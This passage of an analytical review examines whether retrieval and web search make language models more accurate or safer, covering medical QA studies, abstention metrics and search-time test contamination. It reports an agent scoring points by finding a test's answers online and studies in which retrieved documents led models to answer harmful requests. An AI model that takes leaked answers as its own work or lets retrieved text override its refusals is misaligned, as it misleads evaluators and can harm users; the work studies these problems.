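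Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as factual only if every statement in it was true. With retrieval, the share of factual answers fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of individual statements that were true fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. The share of essential statements that Llama covered also fell by 5.4 points.

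Some of the errors are easy to trace to the passages. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, Llama described the comic-book character Poison Ivy, because the search had returned pages about her. Without documents, GPT-4o correctly judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal. With retrieval it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that may have been accurate but didn't apply to the case.

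### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably how well the corpus fitted the questions. Vollmer and colleagues took every reference answer from the document the system searched, and the search placed 92% of the relevant sections among its top five passages. Kim and colleagues searched 23.9 million biomedical articles along with Wikipedia, textbooks, guidelines and other material, but the 16 passages together supported only a third of the statements a good answer needed.

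Kim and colleagues' data also show that answers can become less complete when the search fails. Among essential statements that no retrieved passage supported, Llama included 51.3% without retrieval and 44.8% with it, while GPT-4o included 64.2% and 62.1%. With retrieval, the models left out things they had been able to supply from training. When a passage did support a statement and the answer cited that passage, Llama's coverage rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This rise is weaker evidence than the fall, because an answer that cites a passage is more likely to repeat what the passage contains.

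The type of question also matters. Of Vollmer and colleagues' 50 questions, 39 asked for facts in the guideline or the level of a recommendation, which one passage can often supply. The exam cases in Kim and colleagues' study contain long patient histories, with many irrelevant details that the search can match. Only 15% of the passages retrieved for these cases were relevant, compared with 28% for the patients' questions.

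Stronger models also have less to gain from retrieval, but this can't explain the disagreement, because the same weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved in one study and not in another. In *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026), it answered 59 questions about 11 US guidelines on preventive care. It got 35% right without documents, 54% with the whole guideline in its prompt and 71% with retrieved passages. It gained nothing from Kim and colleagues' much broader corpus. Some of the rise in *RAG-X* may come from the scoring, which accepted answers close to the reference in wording or meaning, so a model that could copy the guideline's phrasing would match more easily.

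With retrieval, the model answered 71% of the questions correctly, but Sivakumar and colleagues found a passage containing the answer for only 57.6%. The model must therefore have answered at least some of the others from training, or from text that their matching method missed. They classify 33.9% of the answers as "lucky guesses" made without support and 49.2% as effective use. Together these make up 83.1% of the answers, more than the 71% that were correct, so at least one of these groups must include wrong answers.

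*LabSafety Bench* suggests that retrieval can lower accuracy even when the corpus suits the questions. Zhou and colleagues added a standard retrieval system to several models, and accuracy fell for most of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the corpus as material from the US workplace safety agency and the World Health Organization. The questions came from similar sources, so the corpus should have suited them well.

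Zhou and colleagues suggest that accurate but general safety text distracted the models from details of the situation. The search may instead have missed the relevant text, which is how they explain a similar loss with ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant that also uses retrieval. An oracle condition, in which the experimenter gives the model the passage containing the answer, could separate the two explanations. If accuracy still fell, a failed search could not be the cause. Vollmer and colleagues ran an oracle condition with DeepSeek, which scored 4.96 out of 5 with no hallucinations. But their questions had answers that a passage could state outright, while a laboratory scenario may require the model to work out which of many true warnings applies.

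Better retrieval recovered some of the losses in Kim and colleagues' study. They trained a filter on the experts' relevance labels and used the model's draft answer as the search query. On separate multiple-choice tests, Llama improved over its score without retrieval by up to 12 points and GPT-4o by up to 6.6. GPT-4o didn't improve on three tests where it already scored above 86%. These are the best results from six settings for the number of passages, so an operator who had to choose one in advance would probably see smaller gains.

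### How solid is the fall from 42% to 4%?

Blinding failed in Vollmer and colleagues' study. They deleted citations and other signs of retrieval from the answers, then asked the three expert raters to guess which answers had used the guideline. The raters were right 98.5% of the time. A rater who expected retrieval to help could therefore have favoured those answers, even unintentionally. The automated judge wasn't told the condition, but it received the same edited text, including the content that gave the answers away to the experts. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's close agreement with the experts can't show that it was free of their bias.

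For this reason they rank citation groundedness above the judge's scores. Software calculated groundedness from stored search results, without a judge, and it rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%. But as with a support rate, we can't use it to compare the two conditions, because an answer written without passages scores 0% by definition. Neither groundedness nor the search's 92% success rate shows whether the answers became more accurate.

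The hallucination scores depended heavily on who was scoring and when. In an earlier round, the experts flagged 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, but the judge later flagged 36%. In that earlier round, the experts also flagged 4.0% of DeepSeek's answers and 5.3% of Qwen's, both without documents, and 7.3% of the answers from a version of GPT-5 with the guideline uploaded. These are different models, so the ranking doesn't measure the effect of retrieval.

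The experts' standards also seem to have changed between rounds. In the second round they flagged 16.5% of answers overall, close to the judge's 18.2%, even though a larger share of those answers had used retrieval. Their average accuracy rating for the GPT-5 system with the uploaded guideline rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second. The 42% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how often these models make things up.

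The comparison between answers with and without retrieval is more credible than either rate alone, because the judge applied the same definition to both, the rate fell with retrieval in all five models, and the fall remained after adjusting for length. However, the comparison measures agreement with the guideline. The reference answers came from a March 2021 version of the corpus, so an ungrounded answer could be marked down for reflecting newer evidence. The result is good evidence that retrieval helps a model report this guideline, but weaker evidence that it makes the advice better for patients.

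### Could 12 lost answers in 200 be chance?

Kim and colleagues' finding has a different weakness: the fall from 68% to 62% might be due to chance. Factual answers fell from 136 of 200 to 124, a net loss of 12. How convincing this is depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which can't be worked out from the totals.

McNemar's exact test ignores the answers that stayed the same. Suppose $b$ answers became worse and $c$ became better. If retrieval made no difference, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is then

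$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

when $b$ and $c$ differ. The splits below are invented, but each is compatible with the published totals.

| Answers that worsened | Answers that improved | Net loss | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 21 | 9 | 12 | 0.04 |
| 13 | 1 | 12 | 0.002 |

For the last row, $p = 2(1 + 14)/2^{14} \approx 0.002$. The p-value for a net loss of 12 answers is below the conventional 5% threshold only if 30 or fewer answers changed. More may well have changed, because Kim and colleagues generated GPT-4o's answers at a fairly high randomness setting, so some would have changed on a second run without retrieval. Answers in the study also averaged about 20 statements, and a new verdict on any one of them could change the verdict on the whole answer. The experts agreed only moderately on which statements were true.

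The study is therefore weak evidence that retrieval made GPT-4o less factual, but better evidence against a large benefit. With the split of 30 and 18, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 1.

The same test gives a clearer result for DeepSeek in Vollmer and colleagues' study. The judge flagged 13 of its 50 answers without retrieval and 1 with it, which is also a net change of 12. At most one answer can have become worse with retrieval, so the p-value is at most 0.002 however the individual answers changed, and chance is unlikely to explain the change. Bias in the scoring still could, and a significance test can't detect that.

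Combining studies also reduces chance error. Vollmer and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, which found that retrieval improved performance in biomedicine, multiplying the odds of success by 1.35 (pooled odds ratio, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). The same improvement in Kim and colleagues' study would have raised GPT-4o's share of factual answers from 68% to about 74%, but the share fell to 62%.

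The two findings are compatible because the narrow interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, not the range of effects in individual systems. An operator could reasonably start by expecting a modest benefit, but they can't use the average to determine whether their own corpus resembles the single guideline or the 23.9 million articles. The average will also be too high if researchers are more likely to publish results for retrieval systems that worked.

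### Comparisons with web search

Many assistants search the web instead of a fixed corpus. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested two such models in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. For the first three subjects, they measured the share of claims that were hallucinated, and for programming, the share of responses with at least one hallucination.

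| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, off | Claude Opus 4.5, on | GPT-5.2-thinking, off | GPT-5.2-thinking, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search reduced the average for both models, but results differed widely between subjects. The only two increases, for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus in programming, are small enough to be due to chance.

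The definition of hallucination makes the reductions hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues told the models to cite a source for each factual claim, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source was wrong or didn't support it. A model without search has to cite from memory, so a true claim with a misremembered reference would count as hallucinated. The figures for law, research and medicine therefore mix false statements with bad citations.

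On the research questions, search cut wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Even with search, the sources did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus's. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

Programming gives a cleaner comparison, because the judge looked for software packages and functions that don't exist instead of checking citations. Search halved the rate of these errors for GPT-5.2 but didn't lower it for Opus. In every subject, only the opening question was certain to be the same with and without search, because another language model wrote the second and third questions in response to the conversation so far.

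### When search finds the test's answers

A model with web access can also find the test itself, because many test questions are public and their answers appear in data repositories, exam-preparation sites and forums. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web repeatedly before it answers, found the answer to an exam question on the homework site Chegg and switched to it. The agent scored a point this way, but it couldn't do the same with a patient's question, which won't have an answer key online.

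Wang and colleagues ran this agent on six medical tests with search off and on, and used an automated judge to find cases where a page contained both the question and its answer.

| Test | Score, off | Score, on | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical questions | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
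| Humanity's Last Exam, medical questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

Leaked answers can raise a score by at most the share of questions they affect. On MedXpertQA they could account for less than 1 point of the 12-point gain, but on MedQA and MMLU they could in principle account for all of the gain. These limits are approximate because the detector missed some leaks, catching 83.3% of those that people identified on Medbullets.

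MedMCQA had by far the most leaks. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and about 85% of the others, compared with 87% overall. Removing the leaked questions would lower its score by only 2 or 3 points, so most of the 15-point gain would probably remain. To confirm this, an evaluator would have to remove the same questions from the retrieval-off condition too, because the leaked questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

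A high rate of leaks doesn't always produce a large gain. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its score rose only from 97% to 99%. It had almost no room to improve, so the test couldn't have shown much about the value of search even without the leaks.

Developers' own figures need the same scrutiny. Wang and colleagues quote a score of 25.4% for xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of expert-level questions, and 38.6% with web search. Newer models have replaced Grok 4, but leaked answers could still account for part of such a gain. Fan and colleagues quote 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, for OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking with search. Readers can't tell how much search contributed to such a score unless the developer also reports the score without search. About 3% of SimpleQA's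 reference answers are probably wrong, so 95.1% is close to the highest score a model could legitimately reach.

The simplest defence is to block websites known to host tests, but a blocklist of data repositories would have missed the page on Chegg. Wang and colleagues recommend a sandbox, a fixed collection of documents that every system under test must search. They also recommend restricting access to test questions, using private or newly generated questions, and keeping search logs so that an auditor can see which pages the system opened.

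Restricting the search to reputable sources doesn't by itself prevent leaks. Valyu, a commercial research agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leak rate was 78%. Whether this invalidates the result depends on the purpose of the test. A literature search should find the right article, but finding it shows little about how the system would handle a question that no article has answered.

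Vollmer and colleagues published their 50 questions, reference answers and software so that others could check the work. Their own system could search only the guideline, so it could not find the answers online. But anyone who now gives the same questions to a model with web access will have to check whether it found the published answers.

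## Questions that the documents cannot answer

Most of the comparisons so far between systems with retrieval on and off used questions with a known right answer. People also ask questions that no available document settles or that have no right answer, and the safe response is usually to abstain. Retrieval can make a system better at answering and worse at abstaining, so a test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions to show whether the system has become safer.

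| Question | System answers | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right or wrong answer | Wrongful abstention |
| Unanswerable | Wrong answer | Correct abstention |

### What counts as unanswerable

Some questions have answers that the corpus lacks. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) call these out-of-database requests in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They had a language model write such questions from recent news articles and confirm that none of the passages retrieved from the corpus answered them.

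The model may still be able to answer from its training, but whether it should depends on what the operator wants. An assistant for a company's leave policy shouldn't fill a gap in the handbook with what other companies usually do. A general assistant would be of little use if it refused to name the capital of France whenever a search failed. Researchers also disagree on this. *DeclineCraft* counts a right answer from the model's training as correct, while Trust-Align, a method it covers, trains models to abstain whenever the documents don't state the answer.

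Other questions have no right answer as asked, and adding documents wouldn't help. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, give the examples "How many eggs do tigers lay?", which has a false premise, and "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. A good response corrects the premise or asks which Georgia the user means. An evaluator who accepts only "I don't know" would mark both responses as failures.

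Peng and colleagues' test has six categories: out-of-database requests, false premises, underspecified requests, nonsense ("How do I turn purple into time?"), requests for a format the system can't produce, such as a photo, and harmful requests. Harmful requests need separate tests because the model may have all the information it needs to answer them.

### Measuring abstention

Suppose a test has $N_a$ answerable and $N_u$ unanswerable questions. On the answerable ones, the system gives $R$ right answers and $W_a$ wrong ones, and abstains $A_a$ times. On the unanswerable ones, it gives $W_u$ answers, all wrong, and abstains $A_u$ times. Then

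$$\text{correct abstention} = \frac{A_u}{N_u}, \qquad \text{wrongful abstention} = \frac{A_a}{N_a}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{R + W_a + W_u}{N_a + N_u}, \qquad \text{error among answers} = \frac{W_a + W_u}{R + W_a + W_u}$$

The overall abstention rate is 1 minus coverage, so it doesn't show whether the system abstained on the right questions. Half the questions in Xie and colleagues' test are unanswerable, so a system that refused every question would handle 50% of the test correctly. The nine models they tested with search averaged about 58%.

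A support rate can't fill the gap, because it leaves out abstentions. In *Attribute or Abstain*, Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024) worried that this could reward a model for abstaining too often, so they added a separate score for telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered questions about scientific papers using only the two paragraphs a search had ranked highest, the source supported 78% of its answers, compared with 55% when it received the whole paper and cited from it. But its score on unanswerable questions was 51 with the two paragraphs and 70 with the whole paper. That score combines abstaining on answerable questions with answering unanswerable ones, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 abstained too much or too little.

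Most systems can also attach a confidence score to each answer and abstain when it falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, the share of questions answered, but usually also raises the share of those answers that are wrong. An evaluator can plot this error rate against coverage for each system. A single published abstention rate corresponds to only one point on that curve. If the retrieval system's curve is below the ungrounded model's at every level of coverage, retrieval gives fewer wrong answers however many questions the operator needs answered. If the curves cross, the choice depends on that number.

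### When to answer

The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - c(1 - p)$$

This is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses $c$ points, the system should answer when its probability of being right is above $c/(1 + c)$. This threshold is 50% at $c = 1$, 80% at $c = 4$ and 95% at $c = 19$. If abstaining also does harm and loses $d$ points, the threshold falls to $(c - d)/(1 + c)$, which is 60% at $c = 4$ and $d = 1$.

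The probability $p$ has to include the chance that the question has no answer as asked. A model might assign a 99% probability to Tbilisi being the capital of the country of Georgia. If there is a 60% chance that the user means the country, the answer has a 59% chance of being right.

The rule also fails if the model's confidence is inaccurate, and documents can make it so. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models generally recognised the limits of their knowledge when given helpful passages or none. With unhelpful passages they became overconfident, though they also sometimes refused questions they could have answered. A confidence threshold that works well without documents may let through more wrong answers with them, so an evaluator should set a separate threshold for each condition.

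### More right answers and more wrong ones

The following invented example shows how much the mix of questions matters. Two systems answer the same 1,000 questions, of which 800 are answerable.

| | Ungrounded | Retrieval-augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 510 | 730 |
| Answerable, wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Answerable, abstained | 200 | 20 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 60 | 120 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 140 | 80 |
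| Total wrong answers | 150 | 170 |
| Coverage | 66% | 90% |
| Error among answers | 22.7% | 18.9% |

Retrieval raises accuracy on the answerable questions from 64% to 91%. A test made up only of those questions would also show fewer wrong answers, 50 instead of 90. Over all 1,000 questions, though, wrong answers rise from 150 to 170, because the retrieval system answers twice as many unanswerable questions as the ungrounded one.

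Let $u$ be the share of questions that are unanswerable. Retrieval produces fewer wrong answers if

$$0.0625(1 - u) + 0.6u < 0.1125(1 - u) + 0.3u$$

The left side is the retrieval system's rate of wrong answers and the right side is the ungrounded model's. Solving for $u$ gives $u < 1/7$, or about 14%.

The share can easily be higher among real questions. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) report in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* that the creators of Natural Questions, a dataset built from Google searches, found no relevant text for 50.5% of the questions they started with. Many of these might have been answerable from another corpus, so the share depends on the documents as well as the questions.

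The operator may still be right to keep the documents despite the rise in wrong answers. Part of the rise comes from higher coverage, since the retrieval system answers 900 questions and the ungrounded model only 660. If the retrieval system dropped 240 of its answers at random, it would also answer 660, with about 535 right and 125 wrong. That is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the ungrounded model gives. Using a useful confidence score to choose which answers to drop should do better than choosing at random. This advantage disappears if more than about 37% of questions are unanswerable, because the retrieval system then also has the higher error rate among the questions it answers.

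The comparison also depends on $c$, the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the scoring rule above, the ungrounded model scores $510 - 150c$ points and the retrieval system scores $730 - 170c$, so the ungrounded model scores higher only when $c$ is above 11. But both totals are negative once $c$ exceeds about 4.3. Refusing every question would then score higher than either system, so neither should run with its current threshold.

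### What retrieval does to abstention

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less with retrieval, which would do no harm if the documents had supplied the missing answers. To find out, they separated cases in which the passages were sufficient to answer the question from cases in which they weren't. Passages are sufficient if they allow a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because it could mean Paris, Texas. A false passage can be sufficient, so an answer based on sufficient passages may still be false.

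People labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages in this way, and Joren and colleagues compared the models' responses on the two groups:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Abstained, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |

All three models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient passages, but Gemini and Claude still answered more than a third of them wrongly. Only about 50 questions had insufficient passages, so the differences between models are uncertain. Errors also occurred when the passages were sufficient, so better search alone wouldn't remove every wrong answer.

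Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two of the study's co-authors, report in their post *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient passages. The first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those with insufficient passages, which may be harder.

Harder questions can't explain the whole rise, though. Between 23% and 56% of the questions in each of the study's three datasets had insufficient passages. Even if every question Gemma got wrong without documents had been in the smallest of these groups, its error rate there would have been about 45% ($10.2/0.226$), so the insufficient passages must have added at least 21 points.

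Xie and colleagues ran a more complete comparison of models with search on and off, using 1,188 questions and nine models. With search on, a model could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. They matched answerable and unanswerable questions for length and topic, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by superficial features.

| Models | Right on answerable, off | Right on answerable, on | Abstained on unanswerable, off | Abstained on unanswerable, on |
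|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine (published averages) | 55.5% | 68.8% | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% | 54.2% | 60.8% | 27.5% |
| Average of the other eight | 58.0% | 70.7% | 52.7% | 50.2% |

Xie and colleagues report that search raised average accuracy by 24.0% and lowered average abstention by 12.8%, but these are relative changes. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 13 and abstention fell by 7. Most of the fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, and abstention in the others fell by only 2.5 points on average. The individual results give a nine-model average of 53.6% without search, about a point below the published one. The experiment is good evidence that search helps with answerable questions, but weaker evidence that it seriously harms abstention in larger models.

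It also doesn't show which condition produced fewer wrong answers, because Xie and colleagues report how many answerable questions each model got right but don't divide the rest into wrong answers and abstentions. Without that division, a reader can't calculate a break-even share like the 14% in the invented example.

### Related passages that don't help

Models may abstain less often with retrieval because documents seldom say that something is unknown. Xie and colleagues used a language model to sort the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions. Only 13% to 22% of the passages contained a sign that the question had no answer, such as a statement of uncertainty. Six models abstained on 16% to 20% of questions when every relevant passage seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when every relevant passage suggested that there was none.

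This comparison doesn't prove that the passages caused the abstentions. A question whose search results all express uncertainty may be easier to recognise as unanswerable. Xie and colleagues tested for a causal effect more directly by adding ten artificial documents per question to the corpus, each indicating that the question had no answer. Abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the search may have ranked these documents too low to reach the models, so the small rise doesn't rule out a causal effect.

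Older tests could miss the problem because they used passages with no connection to the question. Abdumalikov and colleagues trained T5-XL, an earlier Google model, to say "unanswerable" when it received a random excerpt. It did so for 98.0% of random excerpts, but for only 1.1% of excerpts that discussed the question without answering it. For example, the model might be asked who plays King Joffrey and receive an excerpt that praised the actor without naming him. Adding unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, which people had written to fit particular passages, to the training data raised abstention on the related excerpts to 99.9%. The paper doesn't report how often the retrained model abstained wrongly.

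T5-XL is far weaker than current models, so we can't use the 1.1% figure to predict how they behave. But the flaw in the test still matters. Search software picks passages that resemble the question, so an evaluator who uses random passages is testing for a mistake that a working search engine rarely makes.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) offers a useful design, although it doesn't involve retrieval. Eight models answered each of 194 multiple-choice questions twice, once with the right option present and once with a wrong option in its place, and they could abstain both times. Since the question stayed the same, its difficulty can't account for a change in abstention. A retrieval test could make the same comparison by removing the passages that contain the answer, though it would still need a rule for how to treat right answers that the model gives from training.

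### Search settings and types of question

The choice of search software affects abstention too. Peng and colleagues compared 27 configurations of a retrieval system, using 500 answerable questions and 600 unanswerable requests for each dataset. They used a model to judge whether each response to an unanswerable request was acceptable. Its judgments matched people's 81% to 84% of the time, depending on which model they used.

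No configuration was best everywhere. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the simplest vector search tied for the most right answers, 88.4%, but had the lowest share of acceptable responses to unanswerable requests, 49.0%. Another configuration had a higher share of acceptable responses, 59.3%, but fewer right answers, 83.6%. Peng and colleagues combined the two shares into a joint score with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. None of the top three configurations on TriviaQA was in the top three on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

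Some of these changes in ranking may be due to chance, because the top three systems on TriviaQA were only 0.2 points apart. Different weights could also change the order. Peng and colleagues did not test a model without retrieval, so an operator can use their results to choose between retrieval systems but not to judge whether any of them is safer than an ungrounded model.

Results also varied greatly by type of request. With GPT-4o on TriviaQA, 81% of responses were acceptable for out-of-database and false-premise requests each, compared with only 17% for underspecified requests. A test that used only out-of-database requests would make this system look much more cautious than it is.

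### What it costs to make a system abstain

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Xie and colleagues tested three prompts on six models with search: an instruction to consider abstaining, a set of examples, and a separate step in which the model first judged whether the question had an answer. Average abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to between 60.2% and 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points on average, though Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.5 points with the simple instruction. The models without search didn't get these prompts, so it remains unclear whether search is better when both groups have equally good prompts.

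Stricter prompts can cost much more. Peng and colleagues tried three on MuSiQue:

| Prompt | Answerable questions answered | Answerable questions right | Acceptable on unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79.6% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| Restrictive | 59.0% | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| Most restrictive | 25.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

If every right response also counted as answered, the restrictive prompt cut wrong answers from 30.6% to 15.0% of answerable questions and reduced right answers by 5 percentage points. The most restrictive prompt reduced wrong answers by another 6 points but right answers by 28. It would be worth using only if a wrong answer did several times as much harm as a right one did good.

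A user's wording can matter as much as the operator's prompt. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received evidence that didn't settle the question. When the conversation already contained a confident answer from the assistant, Google's Gemma abstained 31.9 points less often. When a user insisted on a claim, OpenAI's gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the rise may reflect that request more than the insistence. Either way, an abstention rate measured with neutral questions may not hold for users who already have a firm belief.

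Training a model to abstain has had mixed results. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples. For 400 questions with insufficient passages, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". On MuSiQue, abstention fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training on the original answers alone removed abstention entirely, so the "I don't know" examples helped a little, but not enough to offset training on the other 1,600.

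*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, and reports that the model had the best overall results on the paper's own set of unanswerable questions. In *DeclineCraft*'s test with retrieved documents, the model scored 44.9%, below the 49.1% of the model it started from, largely because it abstained on answerable questions. Its training did not include documents, so a model that abstains well without documents may not do so with them.

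*DeclineCraft* also includes two Trust-Align models. The smaller one abstained on 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which the original model, before Trust-Align training, had answered correctly. On the questions it did attempt, it was about as accurate as the original (52.2% against 50.3%). Its accuracy should have risen much more if it had mainly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Part of the loss comes from the conflicting definitions, because Trust-Align discourages answers from memory that this test accepts. But the training mostly made the model answer fewer questions, without making it much better at choosing when to abstain.

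A separate check on each answer avoids retraining the model. Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many right answers, because the stronger models in Joren and colleagues' study got 35% to 62% of such questions right. Some were yes/no questions that a guess could get right, and for others the model had learned the answer in training. Joren and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict errors from whether the passages were sufficient and how confident the language model was. The operator can then choose how high the predicted risk of error must be before the system abstains.

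On HotpotQA, another set of questions that often require several facts, this method raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 5% at around 70% coverage, compared with using confidence alone. It didn't help Gemma on MuSiQue, where the model got few questions right to begin with. Unlike a stricter threshold, this method can improve the error-coverage curve itself, because it changes which questions a system answers at a given coverage.

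Google has since used the sufficiency check to trigger more searching. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that identifies what is missing from the passages and searches again. By the company's own measurements, the system answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly even when it had to choose between four collections of documents. The post reports no results for unanswerable questions. In Xie and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o4-mini stopped gaining accuracy after about seven searches, while its abstention on unanswerable questions kept falling as the limit on searches rose. Repeated searching may find answers that a single search would miss, but a high score on answerable questions doesn't show whether the system will stop when the documents don't contain the answer.

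## Harms that retrieval can add

Retrieval adds two risks that a model answering without documents doesn't have. The model can repeat a false passage from a retrieved document, and retrieved documents can weaken its refusal of a dangerous request. An evaluator therefore has to weigh any drop in ordinary mistakes against the results of tests for these harms.

### Harmful requests and harmless documents

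In the experiment by An and colleagues, BM25 retrieved five paragraphs from English Wikipedia for each of the 5,592 harmful questions. The eleven models answered under three conditions: without documents, with instructions to use only the documents, and with instructions to combine the documents with their own knowledge. An automated judge, Meta's Llama Guard 2, labelled each response safe or unsafe. The two sets of instructions gave nearly the same results, so most of the analysis covers the "documents only" condition.

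An and colleagues also labelled the documents, in sets of five. They counted a set as unsafe if both Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B classified at least one of its paragraphs as unsafe. By this rule, 94.7% of the sets were safe.

| Model | Unsafe responses, no documents | After safe documents | After unsafe documents | All questions, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
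| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
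| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

The last column weights the rates after safe and unsafe documents by how often each kind of set occurred. For Llama-3-8B, this gives

$$0.947 \times 0.079 + 0.053 \times 0.315 \approx 0.0748 + 0.0167 = 0.0915$$

This matches the published 9.2%, apart from rounding. The share of unsafe responses that followed safe documents is $0.0748/0.0915$, or about 82%.

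Unsafe documents made an unsafe response about four times as likely, which is compatible with the 82% because such documents were rare. Removing them all would have lowered the rate of unsafe responses only from 9.2% to 7.9%, assuming the affected questions then had the same rate as the rest. Llama-3-8B would therefore still have been far less safe than it was without documents.

The judges may have missed some unsafe documents, especially since both had to agree. But they would have had to miss a great many to explain the result. If truly safe documents left Llama-3-8B's rate at 0.3% and unsafe ones, including those missed, raised it to 31.5%, about 28.5% of the sets would have to be unsafe to produce an overall rate of 9.2%. That is more than five times as many as the judges found.

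An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe responses that followed safe documents. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, it used a document on how to counter climate change denial to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. In others, it added dangerous information from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that the model treats the request as a summarising task, which its safety training didn't cover. Even one document could change a model's behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse.

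The documents also seemed to widen the range of harm. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Part of this is probably because there were more unsafe responses to spread across the categories, with about 17 (0.3% of the questions) without documents and more than 500 (9.2%) with them.

### The models that barely changed

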